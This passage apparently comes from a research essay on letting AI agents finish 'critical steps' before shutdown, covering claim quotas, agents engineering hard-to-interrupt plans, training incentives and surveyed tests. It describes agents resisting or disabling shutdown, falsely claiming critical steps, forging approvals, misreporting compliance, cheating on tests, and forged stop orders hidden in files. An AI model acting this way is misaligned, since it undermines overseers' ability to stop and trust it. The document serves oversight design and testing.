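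All these limits apply within one job, so an agent could still make a false claim in every job. A quota, which fixes the number of claims allowed across a series of jobs, gives the agent a reason not to.

Suppose the company expects twenty stop requests in a year. From experience, it knows that about a quarter arrive when an interruption would do real damage, so it gives the agent five claims for the year. Being allowed to finish is worth 10 to the agent if an interruption would ruin the migration and 1 if an interruption would only delay it. Without a quota, the agent does best to claim protection all twenty times, for a total of 5 × 10 + 15 × 1 = 65. With five claims, it does best to use them on the five requests that would ruin the migration, for a total of 50. If it uses one where stopping would only cause a delay, it gains 1 but has no claim left for the last damaging request, and its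 total falls to 41.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a general result of this kind. In one of their examples, two people vote on a series of questions, and each cares strongly about some outcomes and weakly about others. If a single vote were decided by strength of feeling, each voter would always claim to care strongly. But if they vote on many questions and must report strong feelings on exactly half of them, each does best to save those reports for the questions they care about most.

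Jackson and Sonnenschein showed that as the number of linked decisions grows, people can do well by being as truthful as the quota permits, and the share of wrong decisions falls towards zero. The method needs no fines or payments, which makes it easier to apply to software. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected the paper's definition of approximate truthfulness, but the share of lies still falls towards zero. Townsend's 1982 model, which Jackson and Sonnenschein name as a forerunner, is closer to a stop exception because it limits how often a person with an uncertain income may claim to have had a bad year.

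The theorem requires many independent decisions of the same kind, known frequencies for each kind of case, and benefits that add up across decisions. It also assumes that people report on all the decisions together, whereas stop requests arrive one at a time, so an agent with an unused claim at the last request of the year loses nothing by falsely claiming that a step is critical.

Twenty requests are also too few for the averages to be reliable. If each has an independent 25% chance of arriving at a dangerous moment, more than five will do so in about 38% of years, and in those years even an honest agent will run out of claims. A quota of eight reduces that risk to about 4% but leaves three claims to spare in an average year. With 2,000 requests, a quota of 535 is only about 7% above the average need and would be too small less than 4% of the time. A company with many similar jobs can therefore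 set a quota that is much tighter relative to its average need.

Quotas work badly for rare emergencies. If only one stop request in a thousand arrives at a dangerous moment, the company can't estimate the frequency well, and a quota of one leaves the second emergency unprotected. Emergencies may also cluster, since one payment provider's failure may disrupt a dozen migrations on the same day. The agent could then use up its quota for the year without making a false claim.

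A quota also fails if the agent doesn't care about later tasks. An agent that treats each migration as the only one will claim protection at the first five requests, even when it doesn't need protection. On average, between three and four of the remaining fifteen requests will then arrive at a dangerous moment when the agent has no claims left, and the repairs would cost about $75,000 at $20,000 each. Training an agent to care about later tasks would make the quota work better, but by Thornley's third theorem, a more patient agent will also give up more to influence whether anyone shuts it down.

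An agent that wants only to keep running is another difficult case. It gains equally from true and false claims, so it has no reason to save its claims for real emergencies. The quota still limits how many stops it can delay, but no longer gives it a reason to tell the truth.

For these reasons, the harness should not automatically reject every claim the agent makes after using up its quota. The agent could keep making claims, but an outside judge would have to verify each one before it took effect, as in the escape clause that Halac and Yared studied. For steps too short for such a check, the harness can rely on its own measurements and needs no quota.

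## Preventing an agent from creating critical steps

If each critical step has a time limit and the agent may not start new ones after a stop request, the delay is at most one critical step. These rules don't affect how often a stop request arrives during a critical step. That depends on the plan, which the agent often chooses.

In the ordinary migration, the agent copies for 40 minutes and then switches over in 90 seconds. It could instead divide the customers into 25 groups. For each group, it would spend 90 seconds freezing the accounts, copying the records and redirecting the customers to the new server, then pause for ten seconds. The job would still take about 42 minutes, but an engineer who pressed stop at a random moment would have a 90% chance of interrupting a group's move.

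An agent that creates a critical step is telling the truth when it claims to be in one. Its fault was choosing that plan, perhaps half an hour earlier, when a safer one was available. Creating critical steps is therefore the hardest abuse to police, because detecting it requires working out what else the agent could have done. Moving customers to the new server in groups also has a legitimate advantage, since a fault in the server would at first affect only a few of them.

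### How the plan changes the wait

Let f be the share of working time that the agent spends in critical steps, L the length of a step, and E the average over all steps. If a stop request arrives at a random moment, the average wait is

f × E[L²] / (2 × E[L])

If every critical step lasts 90 seconds, a shutdown request that arrives during one waits 45 seconds on average. Raising f from 5% to 90% increases the average wait across all requests from 2.25 seconds to 40.5 seconds, even though each step still lasts 90 seconds.

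The formula squares the length because a request is more likely to arrive during a long step than a short one. Suppose half the steps last 10 seconds and half last 170. The mean is still 90, but the long steps fill 170 of every 180 critical seconds, so about 94% of the requests that arrive during a critical step arrive during a long one. At an f of 90%, the average wait rises to about 72.5 seconds. A time limit on each step caps the average wait at f times half the limit. With a limit of 120 seconds, the cap is 54 seconds when f is 90% and 3 seconds when f is 5%.

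An urgent stop has no grace period, so f becomes the chance that stopping does damage. If each repair costs $20,000, an urgent stop costs $1,000 on average when f is 5% and $18,000 when f is 90%. An engineer who knows this may hesitate to press the button. Carey and Everitt had a similar worry about agents that make themselves indispensable.

The formula fails if the agent can predict the stop. If the company halts all agents at 2 a.m. for maintenance, an agent could begin a switchover at 1:59 every night and hardly change f. The harness should therefore refuse any critical step that could run past a scheduled stop.

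### How training could favour such plans

An agent could come to prefer these plans without intending to avoid shutdown, because reinforcement learning makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. In a hypothetical training setup, a stop request arrives at a random moment in 20% of runs, and the harness lets the agent finish any critical step, however long. A finished migration earns 1 and an unfinished one earns 0. An agent whose only critical step is the 90-second switchover finishes about 81% of its runs. An agent that moves a first batch of customers at minute 12 is in a critical step for the remaining 29.5 minutes, so it finishes about 94%, and training therefore favours moving the early batch.

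Leaving interrupted runs out of the training data doesn't solve this. If the agent starts out using each plan equally often, 54% of the finished runs will contain an early batch. After ten rounds of training the agent to imitate its finished runs, the share reaches about 82%. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that selecting completed runs by their rewards can bias learning. Switching off learning when someone presses the button isn't enough either, because the stop still limits the total reward for the run, as *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out.

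A badly designed score could have a similar effect even if nobody ever interrupts the agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a goal. As an illustration, suppose the goal is worth 20, but after reaching it the agent spends about 100 steps back at the start. The intermediate state really costs 1 per step, but the score mistakenly awards 1. The agent then scores about 0.2 per step if it keeps reaching the goal, compared with 1 per step if it stays in the intermediate state. Similarly, a score that gives credit for half-finished switchovers might encourage an agent with a steady supply of migrations to stay mid-switchover.

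### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how to stop interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. In its example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would prefer it to fetch the boxes.

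Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. During the interruption, the agent follows a substitute policy, such as standing still. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as well as it could in a world where nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before.

Whether an algorithm is safely interruptible depends on how it values actions. Q-learning adds the immediate reward to the value of the best action available next, even if an interruption forced the agent to do something else. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the action that actually came next, so its estimates include the effect of interruptions. They proved that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, using a small example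 in which the agent stays where nobody interrupts it and gets 0.9 per step, although it could get 1 per step elsewhere. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change that makes it learn from the action it would have chosen instead of the one the interruption forced on it. They also proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run that agent.

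The results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent faces a finite number of situations, can reach each one from every other, and never stops exploring them. So that the agent can still explore, the button must sometimes fail to interrupt it early in training, and the chance that the button works must rise towards 100% over time. A company could accept these failures in a simulator, but would hardly accept them when the agent is working on a live database.

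Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly towards higher reward, can easily be made safe. They also did not cover interruptions announced in advance, where the agent should prepare its work for the stop. They suggested these might need a completely different solution.

An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to create critical steps, but it also has no reason to avoid them. It would move customers in 25 groups if that were a minute faster, even though that plan has more critical steps.

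Langlois and Everitt (2021) illustrate this indifference in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They trained four algorithms on simplified versions of two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, the agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches directly for the behaviour that earns the most reward, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The algorithms that ignored interference with their actions therefore did so both where this was desirable, with the off switch, and where it was not, with the whisky.

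Langlois and Everitt also proved that maximising reward directly gives an agent an incentive to steer towards situations where interventions constrain it less. Creating a critical step is one way to do this. Developers often train language-model agents with GRPO, a method that attempts a task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), such methods typically credit the final result equally to every action in a run, so an early choice of plan gets credit too. GRPO therefore seems closer to direct reward maximisation than to Q-learning, and the guarantee for Q-learning does not cover agents trained with GRPO.

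### Evidence from training on long tasks

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether training on long tasks leads agents to choose plans that are hard to interrupt. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) calls research on interruptible agents "remarkably sparse", and its benchmark changes the user's instructions mid-task instead of stopping the agent. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their shutdown tests begin only when a shutdown request arrives, so the tests don't cover what an agent does beforehand to prevent one.

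Some of the conditions for the effect exist. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes training coding agents with a reward of 1 for a working repair, 0 for an unfinished run and −1 for a response cut off partway. *KLong* (2026) trains agents on extremely long tasks by raising the time limit in stages. In both cases the system's limits, rather than a person, end the run, but an agent trained this way still loses reward when something cuts it off.

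Models also adapt to such cut-offs. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes scoring any answer that exceeded a length limit as 0, even if it would have been correct. The model could therefore raise its score just by staying within the limit, and its complete answers became more accurate only after about 100 training steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses this effect deliberately, tightening the limit in rounds to teach the model to reason more briefly. *DAPO* (2025) reports that leaving cut-off answers out of the training signal made training much more stable.

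These models avoided the cut-off by finishing sooner, which would make an agent easier to stop. An exception to shutdown for critical steps would give an agent another way to avoid the cut-off, and no one seems to have tested which of the two training would encourage.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) shows how strongly the way a run's ending is scored can shape the behaviour of small language models. On an island grid, each step lowered the score by 1, and reaching either the goal or the water ended the run. Models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water because dying quickly lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search. In another grid, the models found a forbidden shortcut immediately and never discovered the safe route around it. Something similar could happen with migrations if an agent's first successful plan is hard to interrupt,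 because training may reinforce that plan before the agent ever tries a safer one. Çağatan and Zhao tested untrained agents on a grid with an off switch but did not train agents on it. Training one agent with random stops and another without, then comparing their values of f, would address the question more directly.

### Permission before the step begins

The best time to refuse a critical step that an agent has manufactured is before the step starts. A refusal during the copying causes the company at most a delay, but refusing to protect the step from shutdown once a group of customers is half-moved damages their accounts.

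The harness should therefore hold back the first command of any critical step until an outside judge approves the step. In its request, the agent states how long the step will take, what harm an interruption would do, and why it can't do the same work more safely.

This fails if an agent begins without asking. To prevent that, the harness can let the agent read the old database and write copies to the new one, but withhold permission to redirect live customers. The agent then can't move an early batch at minute 12, whatever it calls the step. Interrupted rehearsals will already have shown the designer which commands create the danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. That party therefore has good reason to control when the agent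 can start a critical step.

### Comparison with a plan that is easier to interrupt

A judge who considers only the proposed step can't tell whether it was avoidable, so the request should include at least one alternative plan. For the migration, using the earlier invented figures and no time limit on steps, the comparison looks like this:

| Plan | Share of time in critical steps | Average wait for an ordinary stop | Average repair cost of an urgent stop |
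|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, then change one shared entry | 0.2% | Under 0.01 seconds | $32 |
| Copy, then switch nine applications | 3.6% | 1.6 seconds | $720 |
| Move 25 groups in turn | 90% | 40.5 seconds | $18,000 |
| Move a first batch at minute 12 | 71% | 629 seconds | $14,200 |

The repair costs are based on $20,000 per interruption. This probably overstates the cost of the plan with 25 groups, because an interruption damages only one group. If repairing one group costs $800, an urgent stop costs $720 on average, the same as in the plan that switches nine applications. The judge should therefore compare expected costs as well as values of f.

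A group that costs only $800 to repair also needs little protection. If the agent is overloading a server at $50 a second, letting it finish the group is worthwhile only when less than 16 seconds remain. With a short grace period, the plan with 25 groups may be acceptable.

### A ceiling on the share of time

The harness can enforce a ceiling on f, the fraction of time spent in critical steps, without anyone having to think of a better plan. It adds up the critical seconds in the past hour and refuses any new critical step that could take the total over the ceiling. A 5% ceiling allows 180 seconds an hour, enough for two 90-second switchovers. If several agents work on the same job, the harness counts every second in which at least one of them is in a critical step.

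The ceiling on the share of time an agent spends in critical steps has to apply over a short period. A ceiling of 5% over a 30-day month would allow 36 hours of critical steps, and an agent could use them all in a row.

A ceiling limits necessary steps as well as unnecessary ones. At two groups an hour, moving 25 groups would take more than half a day instead of 42 minutes. If the company has a good reason for using groups, an engineer can raise the ceiling for that job after comparing the plans. The agent should not be able to raise it.

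### Emergencies that the claimant created

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in police work. U.S. police generally need a warrant to search a home, but they may enter without one to prevent the imminent destruction of evidence. In the case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Kentucky v. King* (2011), officers smelled marijuana outside an apartment, banged on the door and shouted "police". They heard movement, concluded that someone was about to destroy evidence, and kicked the door in. Kentucky's highest court ruled the search invalid because the officers should have foreseen that knocking would cause the emergency.

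The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one. It held that police may rely on an emergency unless they created it by violating the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, or by threatening to violate it. Banging on a door is lawful, so the officers could rely on the emergency if one existed.

The Court rejected several stricter tests that lower courts had used. It declined to ask whether officers had acted in bad faith, because it prefers objective standards to judgments about motive. It rejected a foreseeability test because officers would have to guess how likely an emergency had to be before they lost the right to act on it. The Court also refused to penalise officers who had time to get a warrant but didn't, since they may have good reasons to wait, such as wanting to talk to the occupants first. And it thought a test based on good police practice would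 give officers no clear guidance.

Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that the urgency must exist when the police arrive and must not result from their own conduct. The officers could have guarded the apartment while someone obtained a warrant, and nothing suggested that the people inside were worried about the police before the knock. She objected that police could now "knock, listen, then break the door down" even when they had ample time to ask a judge for a warrant.

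Under the Court's test, an agent would keep its protection unless it broke a rule in creating the critical step. A reviewer could usually check this in the harness's log without guessing at the agent's motive. But if no rule governs the choice of plan, an agent that moves customers in 25 groups for no good reason would still keep its protection. Under Ginsburg's test, it would lose that protection because it had time to ask while the work was still safe to stop.

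Her test suits agents better than it suits police. The majority worried about officers who must make split-second decisions or keep an investigation secret, and neither concern applies to a migration that the company planned in advance. A company can also combine the two approaches with a rule that agents must get permission before starting a critical step. An agent that starts one without permission then breaks the rule, and the company can see the violation in the log.

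The legal penalty is harder to apply to agents. A court can exclude evidence from an unlawful search afterwards, but a harness that leaves a half-finished step unprotected harms the company and its customers, while the agent loses only running time. It is better to cut the agent off and let a recovery script complete or reverse the step, which denies the agent extra time without splitting the orders. If no script covers the situation, the engineer may have to let the agent finish.

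The company can then withdraw the agent's permission to propose critical steps in later jobs. In training, developers can also score such runs as failures, which would remove the advantage the early batch had in the earlier example.

### The cost to honest work

Requiring permission to enter each critical step can slow honest work considerably. If an engineer needs five minutes to review each of the 25 groups, the reviews take 125 minutes, three times as long as the migration. Approving the whole plan once takes five minutes, and the engineer can do it during the copying without adding delay. The approval should then fix the number of groups and the time limit for each.

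Some steps can't wait for approval. If the old server's disk starts to fail, the agent may have to move customers immediately, because they could lose data during a five-minute review. The company can approve a few such moves in advance and tie them to a measurement the agent can't alter, such as the disk's own error count.

How much of this is worth doing depends on how agents behave. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that technical methods for making agents accept shutdown can greatly reduce their performance, and that developers need to know how much agents actually resist before accepting that loss. A company can likewise start by measuring f on its own jobs. If its agents spend only 3% of their time in critical steps, a ceiling may be enough, with full reviews only for unusual plans.

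An outside judge may also fail to see the safer plan. The agent might know that changing one shared entry would be enough but leave this out of its request. The judge can ask a separate model to plan the migration without seeing the agent's proposal, but a model trained in the same way may miss the same plan. When Çağatan and Zhao prompted their models to question the obvious move, the models explored more at first but still settled on the forbidden shortcut. For common jobs, engineers can reduce this risk by keeping a library of plans they have already interrupted in rehearsal. For an unfamiliar job, the library may have no comparable plan, and the company then has to rely on the ceiling and the time limit.

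## Testing how an agent responds when stopped in mid-task

How strict these limits need to be depends on how a particular agent responds when told to stop, which a company can test before letting the agent handle live orders. Researchers have tested plain stop requests on a large scale, and others have tested whether agents use exceptions that don't apply to them. Nobody seems to have published a test that combines the two, but the existing experiments show how to build one.

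### Stopping recorded work at random points

Biyani and colleagues turn recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests. They cut a recording at a random point, add a stop request, and let a model respond as if the work so far were its own. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs), and SWE-chat (recordings of developers working with a coding agent).

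The test uses six stop messages. One only tells the agent to stop, and the other five announce an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production failure that needs the computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, the cancellation of the task, and the use of 95% of the agent's token budget.

The model can reply TERMINATE to stop, DEFER to postpone the stop or REJECT to refuse it. If it replies VALIDATE, the harness checks the message's digital signature and lets the model choose again. Biyani and colleagues counted a reply as non-compliance if the model deferred, rejected or continued the task. They tested every combination of seven models, 150 recordings, six messages and ten positions, for a total of 63,000 trials.

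Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The models differed widely:

| Model | Non-compliance, SWE-bench | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench | Non-compliance, SWE-chat | Stopped, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 94.1% |
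| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 93.9% |

The table includes the last column because non-compliance leaves out replies in which the agent neither stopped nor did any work, such as empty or malformed ones. On Terminal-Bench these made up 20% of DeepSeek's replies and 14.4% of Qwen's. A live harness might respond to a malformed reply by asking the agent to try again, which would keep it running. A company that runs such a test should therefore report how often the agent stopped as well as how often it refused.

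Qwen's rate was 13 times as high on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench. The tasks may not explain the whole gap, because the two collections also used different reply formats and scoring rules. Whatever the cause, a low rate on one kind of work is weak evidence of a low rate on another, so a company whose agents run database migrations should test them on database migrations. It should also repeat the test for each new model. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 already have successors, for which there seem to be no comparable published results.

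### How the message and its timing affect the response

Biyani and colleagues used a separate model to sort the non-compliant replies by the explanation given. "Task comes first" accounted for 12.0% of these replies on SWE-bench, 22.0% on Terminal-Bench and 25.8% on SWE-chat. "Nearly finished" accounted for 14.4%, 5.4% and 8.0%, respectively. More than half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench gave no reason.

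"Nearly finished" is the closest of these to a claim that a step is critical. In one trial, Kimi K3 verified the signature on a scheduled shutdown, then deferred the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". An outside judge should reject that as grounds for an exception, since waiting does not harm an unsubmitted repair.

Some of the non-compliance looks like confusion about the commands. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat cases with a usable label, the model accepted the stop in its explanation but sent DEFER. For the plain "stop now" message, the share was 46.2%. Nearly all the non-compliance with that message came from Qwen, so Qwen's 18.2% non-compliance rate for it probably overstates the model's resistance. A test of a stop exception should use commands that are hard to mix up and include a few trial runs to check that the model understands them.

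The cancellation message produced the least non-compliance on all three collections, between 0.3% and 1.1%. An agent that receives it learns that nobody will use its changes, so finishing the work would serve no purpose. This is consistent with agents continuing mainly to finish their tasks, although the six messages also differ in other ways. Some models treated the token-budget message as a deadline. Kimi, for example, responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

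The effect of timing differed between collections. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last. "Nearly finished" explanations never appeared in the first three tenths and were most common in the ninth. On Terminal-Bench, the overall rate peaked at 4.5% just after the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, partly because fewer replies prioritized the task or described it as nearly finished. Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% in the first tenth to 2.9% in the last, largely because it described fewer requests as suspicious. On SWE-chat, the rate hardly changed. Timing was measured by the number of messages so far, which doesn't show how much work remained.

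Doubt about the sender explains part of the non-compliance. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 38.6% of their non-compliant replies. Most of those replies came from Qwen, and few came after a signature check. But agents sometimes did not comply even after the harness had confirmed the signature. Such cases made up 60.8% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-chat, four-fifths of them were deferrals.

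Biyani and colleagues also ran about 4,200 trials on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench without any signature check. The model did not stop in 502 of them (12%), and in 77% of those 502 it sent neither DEFER nor REJECT. A monitor that detects only open refusals would miss these silent cases.

On Terminal-Bench, reported non-compliance rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5 when the check was absent. These comparisons exaggerate the effect, because every reply that did not stop, defer or reject counted as non-compliance in the trials without the check, but not always in the main trials. Stop rates are easier to compare. Without the check, they fell from 93.9% to 77.0% for Fable and from 73.9% to 52.5% for Qwen, but rose from 71.5% to 93.3% for DeepSeek. On SWE-bench, Fable's stop rate barely changed. The check still seems to help most models, but by less than the non-compliance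 figures imply.

A forged stop request can halt an agent that obeys without checking the source. Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's message in files and query results that the agent read during its task, where the message carried no authority. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 hidden messages and Qwen for none. A company that tests only genuine requests would prefer Gemini and might not notice that anyone who can edit a file can halt it. The risk is greater during a switchover, because a forged stop at the right moment would split the company's orders.

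### Stopping an agent that is still working

A recording can't show what happens after the agent's reply. The model answers once, or twice if it asks for verification, and its commands never run. A reply of TERMINATE in such a test shows that the model chose to stop, but not that a live agent would have stayed stopped.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) interrupted agents during a live task, which was to check a server's disk space, memory and load. The order to halt came after the agent's first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 trials and ran about 2.5 more commands on average. They mentioned the order in all 20 trials where it arrived as a message in the conversation, usually after finishing, but never when it arrived within a command's output. In a later run with the order in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16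 of 20 trials.

These are older models, but Munirathinam also tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on a simulated task. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five each stopped in at most five of 20. A harness that ended the run as soon as it detected the order to stop ended all 120 runs, as its design guaranteed.

Under Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt orders, an agent told to stop should complete only "the minimal step needed to leave a safe state". The trials didn't test this exception. The message to the agents left it out, and checking a server only involves reading data, so no step needed finishing.

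Agents sometimes go further and disable the means of stopping them. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some did so in up to 97% of trials.

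The instruction's strength, clarity and position all changed the results considerably. Models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising, since developers usually put their most important rules in the system prompt. A company should therefore test the text of its stop exception in the same place it will appear in operation.

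In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that these trials involved no significant harm, and that the models had a task to finish and no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Thorstad also reads most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models as possible evidence against widespread resistance. These are fair reasons not to generalise from the 97%. But the designer of a stop exception is mainly concerned with agents that are merely trying to finish a task, and most of the stop requests those agents receive will be ordinary.

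The tester has to rule out a fault in the harness before blaming an agent for continuing after a stop. When Joshi pressed the stop key during a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three attempts the command ran to completion and took effect. Another of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten runs without an identifiable cause. Test programs that don't use an AI model, like Khan's, can isolate such faults. If a scripted agent that always stops appears to keep working, the fault is in the harness.

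### Exceptions that don't apply

The office tasks of Lee and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how agents treat an exception when they don't meet its conditions. Agents broke more rules when told to persist, often by using an emergency option. In the most common pattern, seen in 52 of the 178 cases examined, the agent tried the normal procedure, found it blocked and then used the emergency option. In another 11 cases, the agent used the option without trying the normal procedure.

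The benchmark has 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations. Lee and colleagues wrote three versions of each scenario: one with the rule in an internal document, one with it in the user's request, and one with no rule. The last version identifies agents that seem to follow the rule because they do very little. One of the twelve models, gpt-oss-20b, took the permitted action in only 63.9% of runs without the rule.

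Where the rule appeared mattered more than whether the agent was told to persist. Without persistence instructions, the average model broke a rule in the documentation in 32.2% of runs, but a rule in the user's request in only 4.7%. For Gemma 4 31B, the rates were 66.0% and 1.5%. The conditions for a stop exception therefore probably belong in the agent's instructions for the job rather than in a company handbook that it has to look up.

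The agents rarely overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the violations of documented rules with persistence, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used one of the company's tools. In 89% of the sample that a judge model read, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Half of the violations that persistence added happened before the harness had sent any reminder to continue, so the opening instruction to finish was enough to produce them.

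A few agents changed what the system recorded so that a blocked action could go ahead. One needed a code owner's approval for a software change, so it used an emergency option to make a reviewer who had already approved the change an interim code owner. Another recorded an approval from the finance chief that nobody had given. Both resemble inventing a critical step to avoid shutdown, and a tester who checks only the system's final state may conclude that the rule was satisfied.

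The agents' final reports were unreliable. Of the 178, 60 falsely claimed compliance, as mentioned earlier, 49 described the action without calling it a violation, two left it out, and 67 disclosed the violation. The six models that broke rules most often also tended to disclose least, so self-reports are least useful for the models that a company most needs to monitor. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by having a program check whether the protected item had changed.

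Agents were more open in their reasoning in another study, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026). Twelve models chose suppliers for a company under a regulation that favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning.

When the regulation said "requires" and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine would be $2,400, compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to parents who treated a fine for late pickup from daycare as a price. A stop exception that says "a false claim will cost you one future claim" might have the same effect, so a company should test that wording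 before using it.

An agent that falsely claims to be at a critical step is pleading necessity, as people often do when they break a rule. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports that 94% of the answers that chose an improper shortcut pleaded necessity. One DeepSeek answer said that "a one-day delay seems minor compared to my own survival". But those answers came from a questionnaire in which the researchers told models to assume human impulses. Even then, models chose a shortcut in only 64 of 700 dilemmas, and when they answered as themselves, they did so in only 1 of 700.

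The models' answers to the dilemmas did not reliably predict their actions. Ozer and Nti also gave models small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. GPT-5.6 Sol had never chosen a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of 120 coding runs. The same model almost always stopped when Biyani and colleagues told it to. Obeying a plain stop request and using an exception honestly appear to be separate traits, so a company has to test both.

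Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 runs. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have come from unclear instructions. A stop exception could include a similar sentence, such as "Leaving the migration unfinished is acceptable unless orders are partway between the databases."

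However, clear wording only helps if the agent is trying to follow it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Llama 3.1 70B knowingly misread a request for "some" objects as a request for one in 318 of 480 trials. Better models have long since replaced it, but another experiment in the paper used a helpful method. The model was given an ambiguous tax rule twice, with the reading that led to the lower tax swapped the second time. A model that always reads the rule the same way would get the lower tax in only one version, so a model that gets it in both must be changing its reading to suit its goal.

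### A test of the exception itself

None of these experiments gives an agent an exception to stop orders and measures how often the agent misuses it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests automatically, comes close. In one type of scenario, a stop order arrives just before a queued operation, and deadline pressure tempts the agent to finish the operation first. But an agent that executes the operation always fails the test, so the results don't distinguish a justified delay from an unjustified one.

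To make that distinction, the tester first needs to know which moments are critical. Chen and colleagues offer a useful precedent: they marked the exact step at which a coding agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. For a migration, two engineers could independently label each moment, using the results of the rehearsals in which they interrupted the work. They should finish labelling before they see any of the agent's claims, and set aside the moments they disagree on. The test material should include steps that sound dangerous but aren't, such as one described as "finalising customer records" in which the agent only reads them.

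Next, the tester has to choose when to stop the agent. The switchover takes up 90 seconds of a 41.5-minute job, so only about 11 of 300 stops at random times would land in it. A better plan is to pick 200 random moments inside critical steps and 200 outside them. Some of the outside moments should fall just before and just after the switchover, where an agent that exaggerates the length of its critical steps is most likely to claim falsely that it is in one.

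The tester then runs each stop twice, once with the exception in the agent's instructions and once without. Suppose, with invented results, that an agent with the exception responds like this:

| Moment of the stop | Claims a critical step | Stops | Carries on without a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a critical step (200 stops) | 180 | 16 | 4 |
| At any other time (200 stops) | 30 | 164 | 6 |

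The agent correctly claims that a step is critical at 90% of the stops that come at critical moments, and falsely claims it at 15% of those that come at ordinary moments. It makes the opposite error at 8% of the critical moments, stopping when it should have finished the step. If the same agent without the exception fails to stop at 12 of the 200 ordinary moments, the exception has tripled that number to 36.

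In this test, 30 of the agent's 210 claims (14%) are false. In operation, over 96% of randomly timed stop requests arrive outside the switchover, so about 82% of the same agent's claims would be false. An engineer who relied on the 14% figure would trust the agent far too much.

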